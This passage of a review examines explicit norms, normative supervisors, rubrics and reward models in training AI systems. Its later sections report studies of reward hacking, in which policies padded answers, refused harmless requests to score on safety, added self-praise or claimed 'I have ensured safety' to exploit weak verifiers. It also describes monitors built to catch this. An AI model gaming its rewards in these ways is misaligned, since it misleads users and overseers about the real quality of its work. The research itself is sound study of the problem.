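The therapy assistant is only an illustration. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations by Lisa Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They give no measurements for the language-model version and are still planning to evaluate a full implementation, including with human overseers.

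The reinforcement learning results come from a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. An agent on a 7×7 grid delivers a package across a narrow bridge. If it collides with a person walking over the bridge, it pushes them into the river. Another person walks along the shore and may fall in. They will then drown unless the agent pulls them out. Separate networks learned to deliver the package, rescue people and predict collisions.

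A simulated judge with fixed rules then corrected the agent for 100 episodes. The agent learned two defaults, to rescue anyone in the water and to avoid pushing anyone off the bridge, and a ranking that put rescue higher. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It pushed somebody off the bridge 44 times, which matches the 44 episodes in which it detected a conflict between the two duties, so the ranking controlled its behaviour as intended.

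An agent trained on one combined reward nevertheless did better on the same map. It also delivered every package, but made 874 rescues and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the other person would fall in and waited there, whereas the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before the fall.

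Dargasz considers this overfitting, because a real rescuer would not know how long a person can stay afloat. The point is fair for a fixed map, but the comparison needed to prove it is missing, because the method used to build the combined reward does not work in random environments. Only the reason-based agent was tested with uncertain drowning times.

In those tests every episode began with a conflict, and a collision pushed the person into the water half the time. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed somebody 456 times. At 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed somebody 450 times. Its ranking could not change with the higher risk. Dargasz values this stability because a trivial change in probability cannot flip the agent's priorities, but accepts that a large change arguably should.

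The evidence for modularity is stronger. When Dargasz moved the place where people fall in, both agents performed badly. Replacing only the rescue network restored the reason-based agent's performance, whereas the other agent needed a newly calculated reward weight and complete retraining. This benefit comes from using separate networks and might not require formal reasons.

### Normative supervisors and unforeseen cases

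Keeping norms outside the policy is an older idea. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor that uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, to restrict a trained agent's moves. The agent played Pac-Man under a norm that forbids eating ghosts, even though eating them earns points. Before each move, the supervisor translates the positions on the board into facts and derives which moves are forbidden. The agent then picks the best of the remaining moves. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each one by how many norms it satisfies and how many it violates, then recommends the "lesser evil".

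The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, and the defeasible kind allows exceptions and priorities. In a proof, an applicable rule provides an argument for a conclusion, and rules for the opposite conclusion provide counterarguments. The conclusion stands if each counterargument either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule.

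In batches of 100 games, an agent trained to hunt ghosts ate about 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none with it. With the supervisor, its win rate rose from 87% to 92%. Its average score fell from 1,504 to 1,212, as one would expect once it could no longer earn points for ghosts.

The usual objection to such systems is that nobody can write rules for every case in advance. Jahn and colleagues argue that rule-based approaches need a fixed set of rules that captures the full moral complexity of a setting from the start, which is hardly realistic for a general-purpose system. The rules are also hard to maintain. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) note in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* that a small new requirement can force revisions across many interdependent rules.

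GRACE is designed to work with an incomplete theory, since advisers can add reasons and priorities as cases arise. The supervisor's norms could also be revised. Neufeld and colleagues had their program record every violation, and they used the records to write a new norm that kept Pac-Man out of places where it could be trapped with no lawful move. But a person had to work out the new rule and express it in logic, whereas GRACE is meant to derive the rule from the adviser's objection.

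Rehan and colleagues respond to the objection differently. In their system, a language model drafts formal rules from goals and principles that experts wrote in ordinary language, and an automated solver checks the rules for contradictions before the system adopts them. They tried this in two driving scenarios as a proof of concept.

The drawback of learning case by case is clear in the therapy example, where the system leaves a patient without help before it learns that it should report a risk. Developers could simulate conversations before release, but they would have to foresee the cases to simulate, and that was the original difficulty. Even so, they may find it easier to recognise a bad response than to write a rule in advance that covers the case.

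### Who sets the priorities

In GRACE, the adviser has the final say on norms, and could be a user, an expert committee or a set of principles agreed through public deliberation. Dargasz warns against giving this authority to just any individual or group, or to popular opinion, and suggests involving ethicists, starting from reasons that many ethical theories support, and borrowing from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's judgements into one decision. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ask whether engineers have any right to choose a machine's ethics. These proposals don't settle who should choose the norms, and in the bridge and Pac-Man experiments the researchers chose them.

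Ordinary RLHF has the same problem, but it is less visible. Annotators, and the companies that write their instructions, also decide how much privacy matters compared with safety, but no one can look up the resulting ranking. Written priorities let people see what they disagree about, but do not resolve the disagreement. If one adviser ranks privacy above a risk of harm and another ranks it below, the order cannot include both judgements. Somebody has to overrule one adviser or find a distinction that both accept, such as between an immediate danger and a vague threat.

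### Whether the reward still presses against the boundary

Separating norms from the reward does not change what the policy has learned to favour. Experiments show that a policy can keep favouring acts that the norms forbid. These experiments used game scores and hand-written rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models trained on human choices.

In one test, Neufeld and colleagues also prohibited Pac-Man from eating the power pellets that make ghosts edible. Pac-Man can win without these pellets, yet it won only 13.9% of its games. The ban created more places where ghosts could trap it. The policy also kept recommending the blocked move, and when its second choice was to stand still, Pac-Man sometimes stayed in place until a ghost ate it.

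In another test, the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had broken it. The supervisor allowed the first violation only when every available move was forbidden. Even so, Pac-Man broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, and violations were significantly more frequent than under the permanent ban. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the extra points from later ghosts, which led the learner into more situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. Every move passed the supervisor's check, but the check could not keep the learner out of those situations. They suggest withholding the reward for outcomes that result from a violation.

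A natural remedy is to include the norms in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the theorem prover to penalise forbidden moves during learning and had the agent prioritise avoiding penalties over the game score. Neufeld tested this on a smaller version of Pac-Man with one ghost.

| Training | Supervisor active in the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
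|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Game score and norm penalties | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Game score and norm penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Supervision alone stopped the violations but made the agent much worse at the game. Training on the norms without supervision removed about five sixths of the violations. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that norms should influence learning even when a separate module checks each action.

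These penalties do not cover every kind of norm. If a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, the agent is not penalised for breaking the weaker one, so it has no incentive to avoid the conflict. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) has since extended penalty-based training to exceptions and to duties that arise only after another norm has been broken. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also imposes formal norms on a reward-maximising agent, but leaves conflicts between norms for later work.

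Dargasz encountered the same difficulty on a map with two bridges, one of them blocked by a stationary person. An agent that had learned its route without the safety check kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After training with the check in place, it took the other bridge and delivered every package. But the check relied on a trained network, and when Dargasz moved the person to the other bridge without retraining, the agent pushed them off 438 times and never detected a conflict between its duties.

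Rewards also determined how the agent carried out its duties. The agent and the judge agreed that there was a duty to rescue, but the judge expected the agent to start with whoever had fallen in first. The rescue network's hand-written reward came only when nobody remained in the water, so the network learned to start with the nearest person, who was sometimes someone the agent had just pushed in.

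## The case against adding a symbolic layer

In most of the language-model systems described so far, the formal rules operate on a neural network's output. Critics of symbolic layers conclude that developers should improve the network and leave out the rules. They argue that hand-built structure has usually performed worse than learning, and that human values are too intricate to formalise. They add that language models can already reason about norms in ordinary language.

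### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods able to exploit growing computing power have won in the end. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

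Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve results. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the added knowledge gets in the way because it makes a method complicated and harder to scale. Sutton also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering this complexity.

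AJAR's argument graphs are the kind of hand-built knowledge that Sutton warns against. Critics could also cite Dargasz's bridge experiment, where an agent trained on one combined reward did better on a fixed map than an agent with explicit reasons.

But Sutton's examples have clear measures of success, which RLHF lacks. A chess program wins or loses and a transcript is right or wrong, so more search and learning bring the program closer to its goal. A reward model only estimates what people want, and a policy with more computation can also get better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Sutton's account of computer vision also leaves some room for built-in structure, since modern networks still use convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image). The lesson therefore counts more heavily against hand-written content, such as a list of exceptions to a norm, than against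 a general formula for combining reasons.

### Norms in ordinary language

GRACE needs three defaults and a ranking to handle one hypothetical conversation with a patient, and they still leave a gap. The sentence "protect the patient's privacy unless somebody is in serious danger" expresses much the same rule, provided that the reader knows what serious danger is. A language model can read the sentence, so critics see no reason to translate it into logic.

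Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a constitution, a list of principles in plain English, and no program derives conclusions from it by fixed rules of inference. The model first answers harmful requests, criticises and rewrites its answers using a principle, and trains on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers under one of the principles, and its choices become preference labels for harmlessness. People still supply the labels for helpfulness. A reward model learns from both kinds of label, and the rest is ordinary RLHF.

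Anthropic's later constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, relies even more on the reader's judgement. This long document explains the reasons behind its guidance and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic puts safety and ethics above helpfulness but wants the model to weigh them together, whereas in GRACE a higher-ranked reason defeats a lower one.

### How a reasoning reward model is trained

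Critics can also point to generative reward models, which offer some of the transparency of formal arguments by writing out an evaluation before giving a verdict. Versions that reason at length are called reasoning reward models. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains one in two stages. The model first learns to imitate evaluations written by a stronger model. It then trains on preference pairs, writing an evaluation and a verdict for each, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and −1 if it does not. For chat, it writes a rubric before comparing the answers, while for mathematics and code it first solves the problem itself.

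Such judges can use extra computation to become more accurate, and Sutton argues for methods that do this. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports gains both from longer reasoning and from judging the same answers several times.

RM-R1's reward depends only on the verdict, so the judge can write poor reasons and still get the full reward. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, which also trains the reasons. Its judge writes a list of criteria, a verdict on each one (answer A, answer B or a tie) and a final preference.

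The researchers had a much larger model write evaluations in this format for about 109,000 preference pairs and kept those that ended with the right preference. They trained small Qwen3 models to imitate 20,000 of these evaluations so that the models would learn the format. They split another 10,000 into separate questions about which answer is better on one criterion, and trained a second model, the probe, to answer them. The probe never sees the final preference, so it cannot simply choose the preferred answer.

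Reinforcement learning then uses 5,000 comparisons of medium difficulty, which the judge had got right in two to six out of eight attempts. The judge writes eight new evaluations of each, and every evaluation earns

reward = (1 if the final preference is right) + (share of criteria on which the probe agrees) + 0.2 × (format score)

Suppose the judge picks the right answer and rates it better on all five of its criteria, but only two of those verdicts match the probe's. With a format score of 1, the reward is 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. If the judge kept the same final preference but all five verdicts matched the probe's, the reward would be 2.2. RM-R1's reward would be 1 in both cases. STEP-GRM also has the judge reread its evaluation next to a reference list of criteria, and training most strongly reinforces the words that the reference makes more probable. After training, the judge works without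 the probe or the reference.

Chen and colleagues compared the results with human evaluations. Reinforcement learning on the final preference alone raised accuracy on that preference from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The full method reached 76.7% on the final preference and 65.8% on individual criteria.

### Which kind of reward model judges best

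Researchers compare reward models by how often they pick the better answer. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench has 2,984 cases on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 presents four answers at a time and covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and ties. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and ignores differences in style. According to *C2* (2026), JudgeBench tests whether a judge recognises factually and logically correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. RubricBench consists of hard pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges, with human-written criteria for each pair.

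*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of judge on four of these benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. For all but RubricBench, this is the unweighted average of the category or difficulty scores, excluding ties in RewardBench 2.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 8B, a scalar model (gives only a number) | 96.3 | 84.3 | 92.5 | 61.0 |
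| RM-R1 7B, a reasoning model | 83.0 | 58.4 | 70.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 93.7 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| The same, writing its own criteria first | 82.2 | 78.7 | 73.3 | 59.0 |
| The same, with criteria learned from preferences | 91.0 | 81.5 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| The same, with criteria written by people | not tested | not tested | not tested | 83.1 |

The scalar model leads on the three general benchmarks, which supports the critics. GPT-OSS-120B did worse on all three when it wrote its own criteria first, as one would expect if much of what makes an answer good is hard to list. On RubricBench, however, the scalar model scores more than 20 points below GPT-OSS-120B with good criteria.

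RM-R1 7B is a small model from 2025, and there are better reasoning models. One of the largest RM-R1 models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, while the best scalar model in the *RM-R1* paper scored 70.9%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench for a reasoning model, compared with 70.1% and 62.5% for an earlier Skywork model.

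These wins depend on which models are used for comparison. The newer Skywork model scores 92.5% on RM-Bench, higher than any of these reasoning models. The 8-billion-parameter version of STEP-GRM had the best average among the models that Chen and colleagues compared, but their scalar models were all older. It scored 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench, well below the newer Skywork model, which is about the same size.

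### Learning the criteria instead of writing them

Sun and colleagues' method uses explicit criteria without relying on rules that people wrote in advance. A language model reads pairs of answers from a preference dataset and proposes criteria for distinguishing the better answer from the worse one. These go into a bank of about a thousand, from which a small network picks six for each new prompt.

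The judge then compares two answers on each criterion. An answer gets 1 point if it alone passes, and whichever answer does better gets 0.25. The program multiplies the difference in points on each criterion by a learned weight and adds up the results. Suppose two criteria have weights of 2 and 1. Answer A alone passes the first, and both pass the second, but B does slightly better on it. The total is 2 × 1.25 − 1 × 0.25 = 2.25 in A's favour. To train the weights and the selection of criteria, the researchers use the Bradley-Terry loss with this total in place of the gap between two rewards, plus a penalty for picking near-duplicate criteria. The program also derives new criteria from pairs that it still gets wrong or only just right.

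Accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3% when the six criteria had equal weights instead of learned ones. It fell to 73.5% when the language model proposed criteria that describe a good answer rather than criteria that separate two answers. The method fits Sutton's advice, since its structure is explicit but a program discovers most of its content.

The bank of learned criteria still has gaps. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the system ranked a list of suggestions above the polished text, because it had no criterion for whether an answer does the task. In the safety category of RewardBench 2, the learned criteria lowered the language model's accuracy from 83.3% to 72.4%. Human-written criteria have gaps too. On about 13% of the pairs in RubricBench, the learned criteria led to the right choice when criteria people had written for that specific prompt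 did not.

### Better judges are not always better teachers

A reward model is mainly used to train a policy, and its accuracy on fixed pairs is an imperfect guide to how well it will do this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason with judges that only name the better answer, and used both kinds to train policies to write stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating. The average gap in peak ratings was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

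This result favours plain learned rewards, but it may not reflect what readers like. The ratings came from another language model that, like the answer-only judges, gave only answers and belonged to the Qwen3 family. When a different model judged 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained by answer-only judges in 42 pairs, about as often as chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the gap may not be due to reasoning.

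Developers train models on the judgments of generative reward models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one as the primary reward for an open-weight model. The developers still subtracted a hand-written length penalty because the reward model was biased toward longer responses.

### Written reasons and readable principles

Defenders of symbolic layers reply that a judge's written reasoning may not be what decided its verdict. In an argument graph, a formula computes the conclusion from the arguments, whereas a reasoning reward model writes its reasons and then a conclusion that may contradict them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for giving the same reasons as people, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

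They also found that judges can reach the right verdict while missing the reasons people give. In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips that were at most 100 characters long and included the idea of playing in advance. Human experts preferred answer B because answer A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, although B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and made three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but made none of them. It praised B's emoji and the heading that gave the length as fewer than 100 characters, but did not check the length.

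Training the judge on verdicts alone raised the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons matched those of people reduced the share to almost zero. In RLHF, a policy trained with this judge scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The method uses reasons that people wrote in plain language, so critics of a symbolic layer can adopt it without formal logic. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) extends a similar idea to pairs without human critiques by training another network to predict the reward.

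However, a judge's explanation can match people's reasons without revealing the judge's own. If emoji influenced the verdict, the explanation could still cite the character limit instead. A coherent explanation also doesn't show that the verdict is right. When judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose wrongly, annotators could infer the wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations.

A constitution has a similar weakness. Anyone can read a principle about privacy and object to it, but the text does not show whether the model applied it to a particular conversation, or which principle prevailed when two conflicted. GRACE records which defaults applied and the ranking that decided between them, but not a network's mistakes in reading the message. Amending a constitution also has less predictable effects than adding an argument under DF-QuAD. Developers have to retrain the model and test it on many cases,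 whereas Freedman and colleagues proved that an argument added under DF-QuAD never moves a claim's strength in the wrong direction.

### Rewards that a program can check

Defenders of a symbolic layer can also cite the history of AI against Sutton's conclusion. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models in mathematics and programming, where a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such rule-based rewards as critical to the early reasoning models. These systems are hybrids, in which a neural network generates solutions and explicit rules determine whether those solutions are rewarded.

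Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a robotics study at Tufts University in which a system combining a neural network with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time. The best purely learned model solved it 34% of the time. The hybrid also solved 78% of four-block puzzles, which it had not seen before, while the learned models solved none.

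The comparison with formal proofs fails for human preferences, which have no equivalent of a proof checker. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so any proof it accepts is correct. An argumentation program can likewise check that a conclusion follows from its arguments and their strengths, but those arguments rest on premises such as "politeness matters more than brevity", which people dispute and no program can confirm.

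*RM-R1* calls the reward in its second training stage "verifiable", but the program verifies only that the judge chose the same answer as the preference label. If a careless annotator chose the wrong answer, training rewards the judge for repeating the mistake.

Checking reasoning step by step doesn't carry over easily from mathematics to open-ended tasks either. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, point out that a step in a mathematical solution can be right or wrong by itself, while open-ended tasks often have no single path to a good answer. The reasoning as a whole has to take account of the user's intentions and the trade-offs involved. They therefore had GPT-4o turn preference pairs into checklists of such considerations, and a second language model scored the policy's reasoning against them. When this score was added to an ordinary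 reward for five models, their wins exceeded losses by 8 to 11 percentage points against versions trained without it, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The checklist makes the reward more explicit, but a neural network still decides whether the reasoning satisfies each item.

Many requests mix the two kinds of question. For the Tips advertisements, a few lines of code that counted the characters and searched for the product's name would have caught the faults o3-mini missed. But no program could establish that those faults matter more than leaving out the idea of playing in advance.

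## Does explicit structure prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. For example, if a judge gives higher scores to advertisements with emoji, a policy can learn to put emoji in every advertisement. Supporters of explicit structure expect it to make reward hacking harder, because a developer can read the criteria or arguments, find the loophole and close it. Shan and Shao list this control over what earns a reward as one of the main reasons to use rubrics.

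Explicit structure may not prevent reward hacking, because written criteria are ambiguous and incomplete. A policy can satisfy their wording without serving their purpose. It can pad an answer to make it look complete, refuse harmless requests to score well on safety, or write "I have ensured safety". On this view, a rubric is another imperfect target, and enough training will expose its flaws too. AutoRule's hacking test does not settle the question, because a run with well-tuned settings and no rules resisted hacking equally well.

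### How a learned reward goes wrong

Researchers usually study reward hacking with two reward models. A large "gold" model stands in for human judgement and labels pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy model learns from these labels. Researchers then train a policy to score well on the proxy while tracking its gold score. Gao and colleagues published the best-known results in 2023. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), these results used KL divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities had shifted from the starting model's. The gold score first rose with the square root of this divergence, so quadrupling the divergence only doubled the gain, and then the score declined.

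More preference labels help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to select the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers. The best gold score that a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the score by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fits almost as well. The experiments selected among finished answers rather than training a policy, and they used a gold model in place of human judges. Still, they suggest that developers cannot cheaply solve the problem by collecting more labels, which makes a different kind of reward attractive.

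Judges that write out their reasoning have the same problem. Raychev and colleagues trained a judge to reason before giving its verdict, then used it to train a story-writing policy. The policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge was at 542.

Rubric rewards follow a similar curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a separate medical benchmark. The score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger model fell more than 21 points from its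 peak within 600 steps.

### Mistakes by the verifier

A rubric reward can fail because the verifier credits something the answer does not contain, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained the policy twice, changing only the verifier.

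The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared both with a panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training. The weak verifier matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one matched it on 92% in both fields. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts in similar studies agree with each other.

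Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. The researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three judges reject only the first criterion, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. If only two judges reject it, the rate is zero, so the rate probably understates reward hacking.

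| Field | Verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier in medicine, about two thirds of the policy's apparent gains by the end of training were not real, according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with this share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

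The rate can rise even if wrong credits are not becoming more common, because it also rises when correct ones become rarer. But the rewards suggest hacking, since the weak verifier's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

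The team collected 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit and had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a verifier might credit "gives the dose and warns about the risk" when the answer gives only the dose. In 35%, the verifier inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Writing separate criteria for the dose and the warning might prevent some errors of the first type, but the other types come from loose reading.

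Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. A higher probability means the policy already behaves more as if it had the rubric. Across the four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training, whereas the weak verifier's own reward did not reveal the problem.

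### What the rubric leaves out

A strong verifier did not ensure better answers. The panel compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't have the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

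Using the strong verifier instead of the weak one still reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

The judges without a rubric were language models too, and they may have overlooked medical details that the rubric lists. A dislike of long answers could also have affected their other ratings. However, in a separate count of factual claims, the number of incorrect claims in the answers rose during training, so the lower marks for correctness were probably not due only to the judges' preferences.

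Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. The imbalance is understandable, since an author can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it could be misleading, bloated or false. At these weights, an answer gains about 9 points out of 100 by meeting an extra tenth of the inclusion criteria and loses only 4.3 by failing an extra half of the others. In line with this, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

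This explanation fits the data, but the team did not test it by retraining with different weights, and they ran each configuration only once. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on inclusion. That may be why Gunjal and colleagues saw no drop on HealthBench after removing their criteria about faults. The imbalance also makes a rising HealthBench score weak evidence that answers are getting better overall.

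Readable criteria did not prevent the hacking here, but they made it easier to investigate because the researchers could sort the criteria and add up their weights.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In studies like these, nobody knows the true quality of an answer or when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric and another checks for an irrelevant feature. The policy's reward is the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present, so the researchers can track the two parts separately.

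They planted preferences for four features: certain words, a particular format, blessings and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each preference on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because these features were too rare there for the policy to find them.

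| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | | | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | | | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
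| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The benchmark is IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Its score fell below the starting value in all three hacked VerInstruct runs and in the self-praise run on HealthBench.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. On both datasets, the higher the ratio, the sooner the hacking began. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task already makes a feature with a high ratio more frequent, so the policy soon discovers the bonus. Six runs are not many, but the explanation would also fit the bias toward length, since longer answers are sometimes better. If this is right, policies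 first find the biases that are hardest to tell apart from quality.

The bonus was large relative to the rubric score of 0.5 that an answer had to pass to count as successful, so the experiment shows that a biased judge can cause hacking even when the criteria are explicit, but not how strong such biases are in practice. The policy found the features in the same order when the team varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.

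Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for hacking without access to the separate scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses how the model is hacking, and narrows down when the hacking began. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation failed to detect it in three runs.

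### Making the target harder to exploit

One remedy for reward hacking is to have a program check answers wherever possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a value that a program can check, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model extracts the value from the answer and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it cannot fill in what the answer left out. For the remaining criteria, the language model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

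Yu and colleagues also replace the plain weighted sum, in which extra detail can make up for a wrong answer. They label each criterion as essential or additional, and set the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

They trained a model with 30 billion parameters on three datasets and averaged its scores on 15 benchmarks. The average was 73.5 before training. Rewarding only correct final answers raised it to 76.4–77.4, depending on the dataset, and using the robust rubrics raised it to 77.7–78.2. On many benchmarks, the model rewarded for final answers improved early and then levelled off or got worse, while the one rewarded by rubrics held its gains for longer. The comparison did not include an ordinary rubric reward, so it does not show how much the protections contributed.

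In a separate audit that is more informative on this point, the team wrote 1,000 faulty answers and counted how often the scoring model gave undeserved credit.

| Scoring method | Credit for answers with no final answer | Credit for answers written to fool the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

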